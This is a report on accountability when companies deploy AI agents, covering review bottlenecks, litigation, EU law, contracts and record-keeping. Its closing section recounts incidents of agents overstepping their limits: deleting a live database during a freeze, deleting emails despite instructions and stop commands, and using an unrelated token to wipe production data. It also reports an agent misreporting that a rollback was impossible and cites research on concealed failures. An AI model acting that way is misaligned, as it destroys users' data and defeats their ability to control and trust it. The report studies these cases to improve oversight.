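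This was one company with unusually generous tool budgets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers review more broadly, across 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub, but only for public code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific users may account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey with 239 valid responses, in which 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, though this reflects their impressions rather than counts.

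Vendors tend to report output. Anthropic says business users who adopted Claude Code's auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It also describes customers whose agents work overnight and return finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. These reviewers approve fewer steps but have more finished work to read, and the 25% figure doesn't account for the time they spend reading it.

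### When more code doesn't mean more software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with undetected AI users. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

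Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines what came out of the previous stage with new human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. A value that low means that a lot of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how strong the effect is, take a single stage that gives code and human effort equal weight. The model's formula for output is then

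Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in and H is the human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. (The equal weights are for illustration and aren't an estimate from the paper.)

So a company that wants more finished work from its agents has to speed up the stages that people carry out. It can hire more reviewers, give them better tools or review less, which is the cheapest option. The estimates don't separate review from the other human stages, such as deciding what to build and launching it, and they exclude software that companies build for internal use. Still, when a company reports a large gain in finished work, the estimates are a reason to ask how it sped up the human stages.

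Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose on four app marketplaces, but the total use of those apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps weren't much good or customers hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which. A deployer can have the same problem if it counts closed cases without checking whether they were closed correctly.

### Sign-off in seconds at Cigna

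The health insurer Cigna provides an older and more extreme example of fast approval. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process helps decide whether a plan covers certain tests and treatments. PxDx is not an AI agent in the sense used here, but doctors signed off on its results, so it raises the same question of how much accountability a signature provides.

According to NFP, a benefits consultancy, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the process to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At 6 minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 30,000 hours.

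Cigna called the California lawsuit over PxDx baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through the process, as Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to speed payment for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and to decide whether some services were medically necessary. The plaintiffs say in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims en masse without meaningful medical review.

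In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' direct claim for benefits, but allowed some of them to pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they were the ones using PxDx. According to Courthouse News, the judge replied that this would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which he thought conflicted with the plan's plain language.

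A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna did what the plaintiffs allege. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

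Although the facts are still disputed, the case shows why accountability requires more than a name on each decision. Cigna could identify a doctor for every PxDx denial, but the plaintiffs allege that the doctor had not considered the claim. If the 1.2-second review time is accurate, a doctor asked to justify a particular denial could explain the process but probably nothing about the patient.

Patients also need to know how the insurer reached a decision before they can question it. One plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, alleges that he learned from ProPublica's article that Cigna used PxDx on patients' claims, according to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Three others lost their claims because the judge accepted that they lacked standing to say PxDx had denied their treatment. Cigna had submitted an affidavit on this point from one of its own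 doctors, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. An outsider can rarely tell which process handled a claim, so a deployer that wants to be accountable should record whether a person examined each decision and tell the customer.

### Companies that cut staff and changed course

Estimated time savings often lead to job cuts, which remove the people who could have checked the work. In the invented company, careful review, audits and corrections take 36 hours a day, the work of between four and five full-time clerks. A manager who believed the figure of 97 hours saved would keep less than half of one full-time position, leaving nobody with time to correct mistakes when they surfaced.

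In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It said its original assessment had not adequately accounted for all relevant business considerations, and that the jobs were not redundant.

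Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed course less completely. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents, that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach one. But it kept the assistant, so citing Klarna as proof that AI customer service failed overstates what happened.

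Neither company said it had lost the ability to explain its decisions, so these cases are only indirect evidence about accountability. They are also a biased sample, because a company that cuts staff and is happy with the result has no reversal to report. They do show that early figures can look good even when there is a problem they don't measure. For example, a customer who received a wrong answer and believed it would not necessarily lower Klarna's satisfaction score or add to its repeat inquiries.

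### How agents could improve accountability

The comparison so far may overrate the review that people did before. Even before the increase, people approved about half of the pull requests without comment at the company that He and colleagues studied. If reviewers only glanced at many of those pull requests, the company lost little when it replaced some of the human approvals with automated review. People can also be worse than an automated check at reviewing routine prompts, as Anthropic's testers were.

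Agents may also leave fuller records than people do. A refund clerk might write only "outside return window", whereas an agent's log can include every record it read, every rule it retrieved and the exact time of each action. The log helps reconstruct events, but the agent's stated reasons deserve less trust. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures.

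A company can test whether an agent has improved its records. It could take 50 decisions that clerks made before the agent arrived and 50 that the agent made, all at least three months old. A clerk who handled none of them would try to explain each one to a colleague playing the customer, using only what the file contains. She should check the stated reasons against the order and payment records, so that a fluent but false explanation doesn't count. If she can explain 30 of the clerks' decisions and 45 of the agent's, the agent has improved the company's ability to explain its decisions.

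Another possible benefit is that agents apply rules more consistently. Two clerks may reach different decisions about the same late return, perhaps because one is tired or likes the customer's tone. To compare them with the agent, the company could give 100 requests to two clerks working separately, and give the agent the same requests twice in different wording. If the clerks disagree on 12 and the agent contradicts itself on 3, the agent is more consistent. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, so the company also needs to check them against the right answers.

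The argument I find most often in sales material is that agents free people to work on hard cases. Whether they do depends on how the company uses the time saved.

 

If the invented refund company put 10 of its 64 saved hours into the 200 difficult requests, its clerks could spend 9 minutes on each instead of 6. If they spent more time on each difficult request and caught a larger share of planted errors, that would be good evidence that the agent had freed them for harder work. If the time per difficult request fell, the company would have used the saved hours for something else.

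The evidence from programming is mixed. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, which could well make them better reviewers. Only 25% used it to decide which changes needed their attention, and 13% to choose between pull requests. At the company with the doubling target, the median reviewer commented on no more pull requests than before, so there is little sign that automated review gave reviewers more time for difficult ones.

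### What to report beside a claimed saving

Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers of AI agents largely measure success by task outcomes such as speed, accuracy and throughput. To assess how a saving affected accountability, a deployer needs a few other figures for the same period and the same kinds of case.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review minutes per decision | Divide active review time by reviewed decisions, then by all decisions | A case left open on a screen counts as review |
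| Cases per reviewer | Count the cases each person reviews in a day, by type | An average hides one person who approves most of them |
| Appeals and reversals | Count appeals per 1,000 decisions and the share that succeed | Customers who don't know they can appeal won't |
| Time to correct an error | Count the days from the wrong decision to the remedy, as well as staff minutes | Mistakes that nobody finds don't appear |
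| Decisions nobody can explain | Ask staff to explain a random sample from the records | A fluent explanation may be false |

Companies should report review time both per case reviewed and per decision made. Under careful review, the refund clerks spend 6 minutes on each case they see, but the average across all 1,000 decisions is 1.4 minutes, including the audit. Under nominal review, the figures are 1 minute and 0.2 minutes. A company that reports only the time per case reviewed could send fewer cases to its clerks without that figure changing.

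The number of appeals is informative mainly when combined with how many succeed. If 30 customers appeal refund decisions in a day and 25 win, most of those decisions were wrong, and similar customers who didn't appeal probably got wrong decisions too. Appeals could fall because decisions have improved or because the appeal form has become harder to find. The audit helps distinguish between these because it doesn't depend on customers complaining.

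To check for decisions nobody can explain, the refund company could draw 40 decisions at random each month and give a clerk 15 minutes to explain each one. If she can explain all 40, the company can be 95% confident that it could explain at least 93% of its decisions. At 1,000 decisions a day, up to about 70 could still be unexplainable, so the company should sample refusals and large refunds separately.

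He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review, and how deeply, alongside any target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. People can game review targets too, which is a reason to report several measures together. The company should start collecting these measures before it installs the agent, because it can't reconstruct afterwards how long its clerks used to take to correct a mistake or how many of their decisions they could explain.

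## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

Suppose the invented refund company owes a customer named Ana Silva $400. Her card has expired, so the money has to go by bank transfer. The agent searches for her record, finds two customers with that name, and proposes a transfer to the wrong woman's account. A clerk approves it. By the time Silva complains, the other woman has spent the money.

Five parties contributed to the harm. The model developer released a new version that tends to stop at the first search result. The vendor switched to that version without telling its customers, and its review screen shows clerks a name and an amount but no account number. The integrator built a search that matches names rather than customer numbers. The deployer gives clerks one minute for each review, and the clerk clicked "approve".

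### How accountability gets lost

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which she and her co-authors restated in 2022 (Cooper, Laufer et al.). All four appear in Silva's case.

One is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also found in government. A better search, a screen with more detail or a slower review would each probably have prevented the payment error, so everyone can truthfully say that their own part would have done no harm if somebody else had done theirs properly. Another is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. The vendor can point out that every language model sometimes picks the wrong record, but that doesn't excuse leaving the account number off the screen, which was a design choice.

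Companies can also blame the computer, as this one would if it wrote to Silva that "our AI made an error". The last barrier is ownership without liability, where the vendor keeps its rights to the software and the income from it but disclaims liability for losses in its licence.

These barriers explain cases where nobody answers for a harm, but often the wrong person is blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology, even though the operator had little control over it.

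Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that the plant needed. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the pipes. Early headlines blamed human error.

Elish's other main case, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, is closer to an agent with a review step. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Under the American certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself is the problem, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed. A vendor could likewise say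 that the refund agent worked correctly because it sent the case to a clerk as designed. The log records the clerk's name but has no field for whoever left the account number off her screen.

Elish states several limits to the theory. Faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused six known overdoses in the 1980s, and the manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry had established who was at fault. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly right after publicised accidents. A misdirected $400 won't make the news, so the clerk might get a warning from her manager, or nobody might be blamed and Silva might just have to wait. Elish also writes about whom the public blames rather than who is legally liable, and a few famous accidents can't show how often the pattern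 occurs.

Some operators are still to blame under the theory. If the screen had shown both women's account numbers with a warning, and the clerk had ten minutes and a working "refuse" button, she would deserve a good part of the blame. The company has to know what she saw to judge that fairly.

### The company that uses the system

The company hasn't paid Silva the $400 it owed her. In most legal systems it still owes her the money, and she doesn't have to trace the chain of causes or find out which model the company was using.

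*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at full price and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days, but another page of the website ruled out applications after travel. He booked two flights and applied on time, and the airline refused. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

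Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. (Later accounts often present "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words. They are the tribunal's summary of its position.)

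The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. Air Canada offered no evidence of care and didn't explain what sort of chatbot it was. It also relied on a contract term without producing the contract. It gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way. Perhaps the most practical lesson for deployers is that Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, had better records than the airline.

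A provincial small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and this chatbot only gave information. But it would be odd to hold a company responsible for a chatbot's wrong statement about a refund and not for an agent's wrong payment.

### The vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable as well. Workday sells software that screens job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

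Workday replied that a software vendor is not an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, but let him proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. The judge found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to its tools their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage", as the law firm Proskauer quotes the order.

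A second order, of 22 June 2026, goes further under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Workday argued its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. Judge Lin disagreed. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, a company in Workday's position is directly liable for the regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf. In July she also refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the federal age claims (Morse, 2026, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*).

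No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday asked Judge Lin on 10 November 2026 not to certify a class that could include millions of applicants, and to dissolve a group of more than 15,000 people who had already joined the age claim. She plans to hear the certification question in March.

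Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* say that the plaintiffs' motion puts rejections of Black applicants more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would predict. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the gap in rejection rates could still be small. With 500,000 applicants in each of two groups and a rejection rate near 80%, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points would reach 18 standard deviations.

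Much of the dispute is about who was in control. Workday told The Spokesman-Review that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*). But the complaint quotes Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". A vendor that advertises how little people need to do will find it harder to argue later that people made the decisions.

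The case rests on employment statutes, so it doesn't carry over directly to refunds. But it shows that a court may look at the function a customer handed over to a vendor, whatever the contract calls that vendor. Few such cases exist so far. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that many applicants don't know employers use AI to screen them, which was also an obstacle in the Cigna case.

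### The defence that the AI acted alone

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

The statute changes less than it may seem to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), identified no defendant who had used this defence successfully, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three.

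In Silva's case, the vendor couldn't argue in a Californian court that the agent caused the harm on its own, but it could still argue that the integrator's search caused it. The statute addresses blaming the computer, but not the problem of many hands.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) divides responsibility for human oversight between deployers and providers, who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and market it under their own name. For "high-risk" systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. The deployer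 must also keep the system logs it controls for at least six months.

Together these duties cover both problems Silva's clerk faced, a poor screen from the vendor and too little time from her employer. But the Act probably wouldn't treat a refund agent as high-risk, because its list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits.

Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system it did not build from scratch. This happens if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the integrator extends the refund agent to decide which customers may buy on credit, it could well become the provider of a credit-scoring system, with all the design and documentation duties that follow. The original provider must then usually cooperate and share information,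 unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Whenever a customer asks for a new feature, an integrator should check whether adding it would make the integrator a provider.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which The National Law Review reported in force in July 2026, delayed the Act's high-risk duties. The duties for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

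The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, and it counts software, including AI and cloud services, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer. Nobody can use a contract to exclude liability to the injured person.

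This addresses ownership without liability, though it wouldn't help Silva. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally, but her loss is purely financial. If the agent had deleted her family photographs, she might have a claim for the lost data.

### Moving the cost without moving the power

The companies involved use contracts to divide the cost of harm among themselves. This can leave the party best able to prevent the harm with little reason to do so.

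Suppose the vendor's new model version misdirects 500 transfers of $400 each before anyone notices, a loss of $200,000. The contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, $60,000. The deployer's insurance covers all but the first $10,000 of the deployer's share. Suppose also that such a failure had a 20% chance of happening and that a $20,000 test would have caught it.

| Party (invented figures) | Pays if it happens | Expected loss at 20% | Could it have prevented the loss? |
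|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $60,000 | $12,000 | Yes, by testing the new version |
| Deployer | $10,000 | $2,000 | Only if it knew about the change |
| Insurer | $130,000 | $26,000 | Not directly |

The test is worth buying because it costs $20,000 and avoids an expected loss of $40,000. But it would save the vendor only $12,000 and the deployer $2,000, so neither has a financial reason to pay for it. Without insurance, the deployer's expected loss would be $28,000, and it would have paid for the test if someone had told it that the model was changing.

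The insurer has the most at stake but no access to the software. It can still improve prevention by making tests a condition of cover or charging less to companies that run them. An insurer that asks only for last year's revenue does not improve prevention. Before relying on a policy, the deployer should also check that it covers actions taken by software and purely financial losses to customers.

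Paying for a harm doesn't remove its cause, either. An insurer could pay Silva her $400 within a week, but the search would still match on names.

### Terms to settle before launch

The integrator usually negotiates with both the vendor and the deployer, so it is well placed to settle these terms before the agent handles a real case. The periods are suggestions.

| Term | What to agree | What it would have changed for Silva |
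|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Ten working days' notice and the option to stay on the old version while retesting. Urgent security fixes can go first, with notice the same day. | The company reruns its test cases and finds that the new version picks the first of two matching customers |
| Access to logs | Who stores each log, for how long, in what format, and how fast they must hand it over, including after the contract ends | The company can see that the search returned two customers |
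| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident, who must hear of it and by when. Incidents at the vendor's other customers count if they use the same version. | A misdirected payment at another retailer produces a warning first |
| Liability caps | A cap based on the plausible loss rather than on fees, with no cap for unannounced changes or withheld logs | The vendor bears the cost of the change it failed to announce |
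| Right to suspend | The deployer can stop the agent at any hour without the vendor's consent or a penalty, and somebody has agreed to do the work by hand | The company stops transfers after the first complaint, not the five-hundredth |

The integrator's contracts with its vendor and with the deployer have to match. If the vendor has 72 hours to report an incident to the integrator, the integrator can't guarantee the deployer a report within 24 hours.

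A small integrator may be unable to negotiate with a large vendor that offers only standard terms, but it can still protect itself technically. It can route every message between the agent and the company's systems through its own software and keep a log that doesn't depend on the vendor's records. Some vendors also let customers stay on one model version for a time. If the vendor can change the model without notice, the deployer has a good reason to give the agent fewer permissions, starting by removing its permission to make payments to bank accounts.

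### A record of one decision

To work out who should answer for Silva's payment, someone must be able to reconstruct it. The record needs seven things.

| Part of the record | What to store | Silva's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request and the standing instructions in force at the time | "Please refund my order", and the company's refund rules |
| Data seen | Every result the agent received, including those it didn't use | Two customers named Ana Silva |
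| Tool calls | Each command with its inputs, result and time | A search by name, then a proposed transfer of $400 |
| Permissions | What the agent's login allowed at that moment, and who had granted it | May propose transfers, with a clerk's approval |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tools and review screen | A model version that had arrived four days earlier |
| Approver | Who approved, when, and how long the case was open | A clerk, after 40 seconds |
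| What the approver was shown | An image of the screen, or enough data to rebuild it exactly | A name and an amount, but no account number |

Companies are most likely to leave out the last of these, the screen the clerk saw, which would show that she had no way of knowing the account was wrong. Without it, the record shows only that she approved a payment to the wrong account, so the mistake looks like carelessness.

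The company's record has to include what the agent received and produced, because neither running the agent again nor relying on its later explanation can make up for an incomplete record. The same model may give a different answer the second time, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version.

The AI Act requires deployers to keep such records for at least six months, but a ruling can come much later. Moffatt consulted the chatbot in November 2022, and the tribunal ruled in February 2024, 15 months later. A company should keep its records at least as long as customers can bring claims. But a log full of bank details is worth stealing, so the company can store only the last four digits of an account number, with a reference to the protected customer record, and limit who may open the log.

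### A timed reconstruction

Even when a database has the right fields, people may not be able to put them together, particularly when three companies hold the pieces. An exercise can test whether they can.

Every month, a person outside the refund team runs one dummy refund through the live process, with the payment blocked, and keeps a sealed note of everything that happened. Three months later, she gives the case number to two people who know nothing about the case, one employed by the deployer and one by the integrator. They have two hours and may use the stored records and any access to the vendor's logs that the contract provides. They may not call an engineer they know, because that engineer might have left by the time of a real dispute. They write down all seven parts of the record and the time they found each one. Then they name one change that would have prevented the payment if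 it had been wrong, and the party that could have made that change.

The organiser compares their account with her sealed note. A wrong answer is worse than a missing one, because the company might have repeated it to a customer or a court. Suppose the pair find the instruction and the tool calls within 20 minutes and the model version after another hour, but never find the screen. The company then knows it couldn't tell whether a clerk had a fair chance to catch a mistake. It should store the screens before it disciplines anyone for approving a bad payment.

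A clerk explaining an old decision to a customer needs only the company's own files. This exercise also tests vendor contracts, so a vendor that takes nine days to produce a log fails even if the log is perfect. Because dummy cases tend to be tidy, the organiser should sometimes pick a real complaint, for which no sealed note exists.

### Should the deployer own the outcome?

One view is that the deployer should answer for whatever its agent does, because it chose to use the agent, profits from the time saved, and can switch the agent off. A customer also knows the deployer and has probably never heard of the other companies involved. Moffatt didn't need to find out who had built the chatbot, and requiring that would have defeated most claims of $800.

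The objection is that holding the deployer responsible can turn it into another crumple zone, blamed for errors it had little control over. A small shop that buys a refund agent has no say over how the vendor trains or updates the model. If the shop pays for every error, the vendor has less reason to prevent them, as with the capped contract.

The rival view is that each party should answer for the parts it controls. The vendor would answer for the model change and the screen, the integrator for the search, and the deployer for the one-minute reviews. This is fairer, and it puts the cost of harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The California ruling that Workday is liable for its own activities is consistent with this view.

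But it is hard to establish after the event who controlled what. Silva lost her money because the model acted too quickly, the search was too loose and the screen showed too little, and no single part had to be defective. Elish makes the same observation about Flight 447, where the certification covered the autopilot as software, but the accident arose from the interaction between the autopilot and the pilots. The rule also rewards companies for appearing to control as little as possible. A vendor can add an approval button, call it human oversight, and say that the customer decides everything.

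The two views conflict less once we ask whom each party answers to. The deployer should answer fully to the customer, without waiting for the other companies to agree. The companies should then divide the cost among themselves according to what each could have prevented. Silva gets her $400 and an explanation from the company she dealt with, and that company recovers part of the loss from the vendor. To recover it, the deployer needs logs that prove what happened, and even then recovery fails if the vendor's liability cap is tiny or the vendor has gone bankrupt. A deployer that can't get decent terms has to accept the first view, and should give the agent only the powers whose mistakes it can afford.

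### Conditions for the named owner

One person at the deploying organization has to give that answer. A named owner without power would only take the blame, as the clerk would. The owner should meet these conditions before the agent starts work.

- She can suspend the agent, or any one of its permissions, without asking anybody. The company has tried this in a drill, and the vendor contract allows it.
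- She hears about model changes before they take effect, and about incidents, complaints and reviewers' test results as they come in. She doesn't depend on the vendor's monthly summary.
- She understands the work well enough to doubt a good-looking report. For refunds, she should have handled some herself.
- She controls enough of the budget to add clerks or repair a screen. If stopping the agent is her only remedy, she will put off using it.
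- Her pay and her standing don't depend mainly on the hours the agent saves.
- She has time for the job. Someone who owns forty agents can probably sign for all of them and explain none.
- Somebody outside her team questions her at set intervals and can impose consequences, as accountability requires.
- A deputy with the same powers covers nights and holidays, and she hands over in writing when she leaves.

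The proposed owner must also be free to decline. If a manager asks her to own an agent whose logs she can't read and whose model can change overnight, refusing is responsible, and the company should record her reasons. It can then fix the gaps, remove the permissions that worry her, or make the executive who still wants to launch the agent its owner.

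## Which warning signs have come from real deployments?

Before a manager accepts responsibility for an agent, she can compare it with others that have gone wrong. In most of the well-documented cases from July 2025 to November 2026, the agent had access to something its task didn't require, and the only safeguard was a written instruction. Someone could have checked for both conditions in advance.

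### A code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform that builds applications from plain-language requests. The agent could write code and run database commands. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to protect live systems and told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025). The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

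Both controls were text, and nothing in the software blocked a deletion during a freeze. The agent was connected to the live data even though it was still building the application. Anyone could have spotted this beforehand by asking which database the agent was writing to. Lemkin also had a vaguer warning. Huang reports that Lemkin had put key limits in capital letters and that his trust was fading by the ninth day, when the deletion happened. He probably used capitals because he had already seen a rule broken.

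According to the agent's messages after the deletion, a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Lemkin wrote in a post, reproduced by LatestLY, that he tried one and it worked. If he had believed the messages, he might have started rebuilding records that the rollback could restore. The agent also generated an explanation for the deletion, that it had "panicked" at empty query results, but this is poor evidence of the real cause.

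Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly within about two days, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most because it would have prevented this deletion regardless of the agent's instructions.

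### Stop messages that went to the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini at her home. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she agreed. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails anyway. Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued, and she had to run to the computer to end the process.

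Her two controls failed for different reasons. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue thinks the instruction to wait disappeared during compaction, when the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Her inference is plausible. The stop commands failed because they were only messages to the agent. Ending the process on the computer didn't depend on the agent.

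She had tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox, where it did well. If compaction was the cause, that test was unlikely to reveal it, because a small inbox is unlikely to trigger compaction. The warning sign was that the real job was larger than the test. A company can avoid the same mistake by running the agent on a full copy of the live data and checking that the agent can be stopped from whatever device the person on call will carry.

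Yue was the user, the overseer and the owner, so nobody else had to answer for the loss. A PC Gamer headline blamed a "rookie error", but Yue works on AI safety, so deployers shouldn't count on expertise to prevent such errors. A mail login that could label messages but not delete them would have protected experts and novices equally well.

### A token from an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about 30 hours after the task went wrong.

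1. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that a login didn't work.
2. It searched for another way in and found an API token, a kind of password for software, in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and deleted a storage volume.
4. The volume held the live database and its recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

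Crane says in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) that he was watching from his computer and realised what had happened when customers began to text him. On the five-level scale, he was an observer who could switch the agent off, but nine seconds was not enough time to do so.

The controls on the agent were written rules. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own both prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Railway had a real safeguard, a 48-hour delay before deletions took effect, but it covered only deletions made through the dashboard. A command sent straight to Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without confirmation.

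Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, giving the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and the easiest route gave the widest access. Crane's argument is stronger on one point, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works rather than which actions it permits. A token for managing live domains might therefore still have been able to delete live data.

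On the Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database. It kept disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. The lasting loss was much smaller than Crane feared when he wrote.

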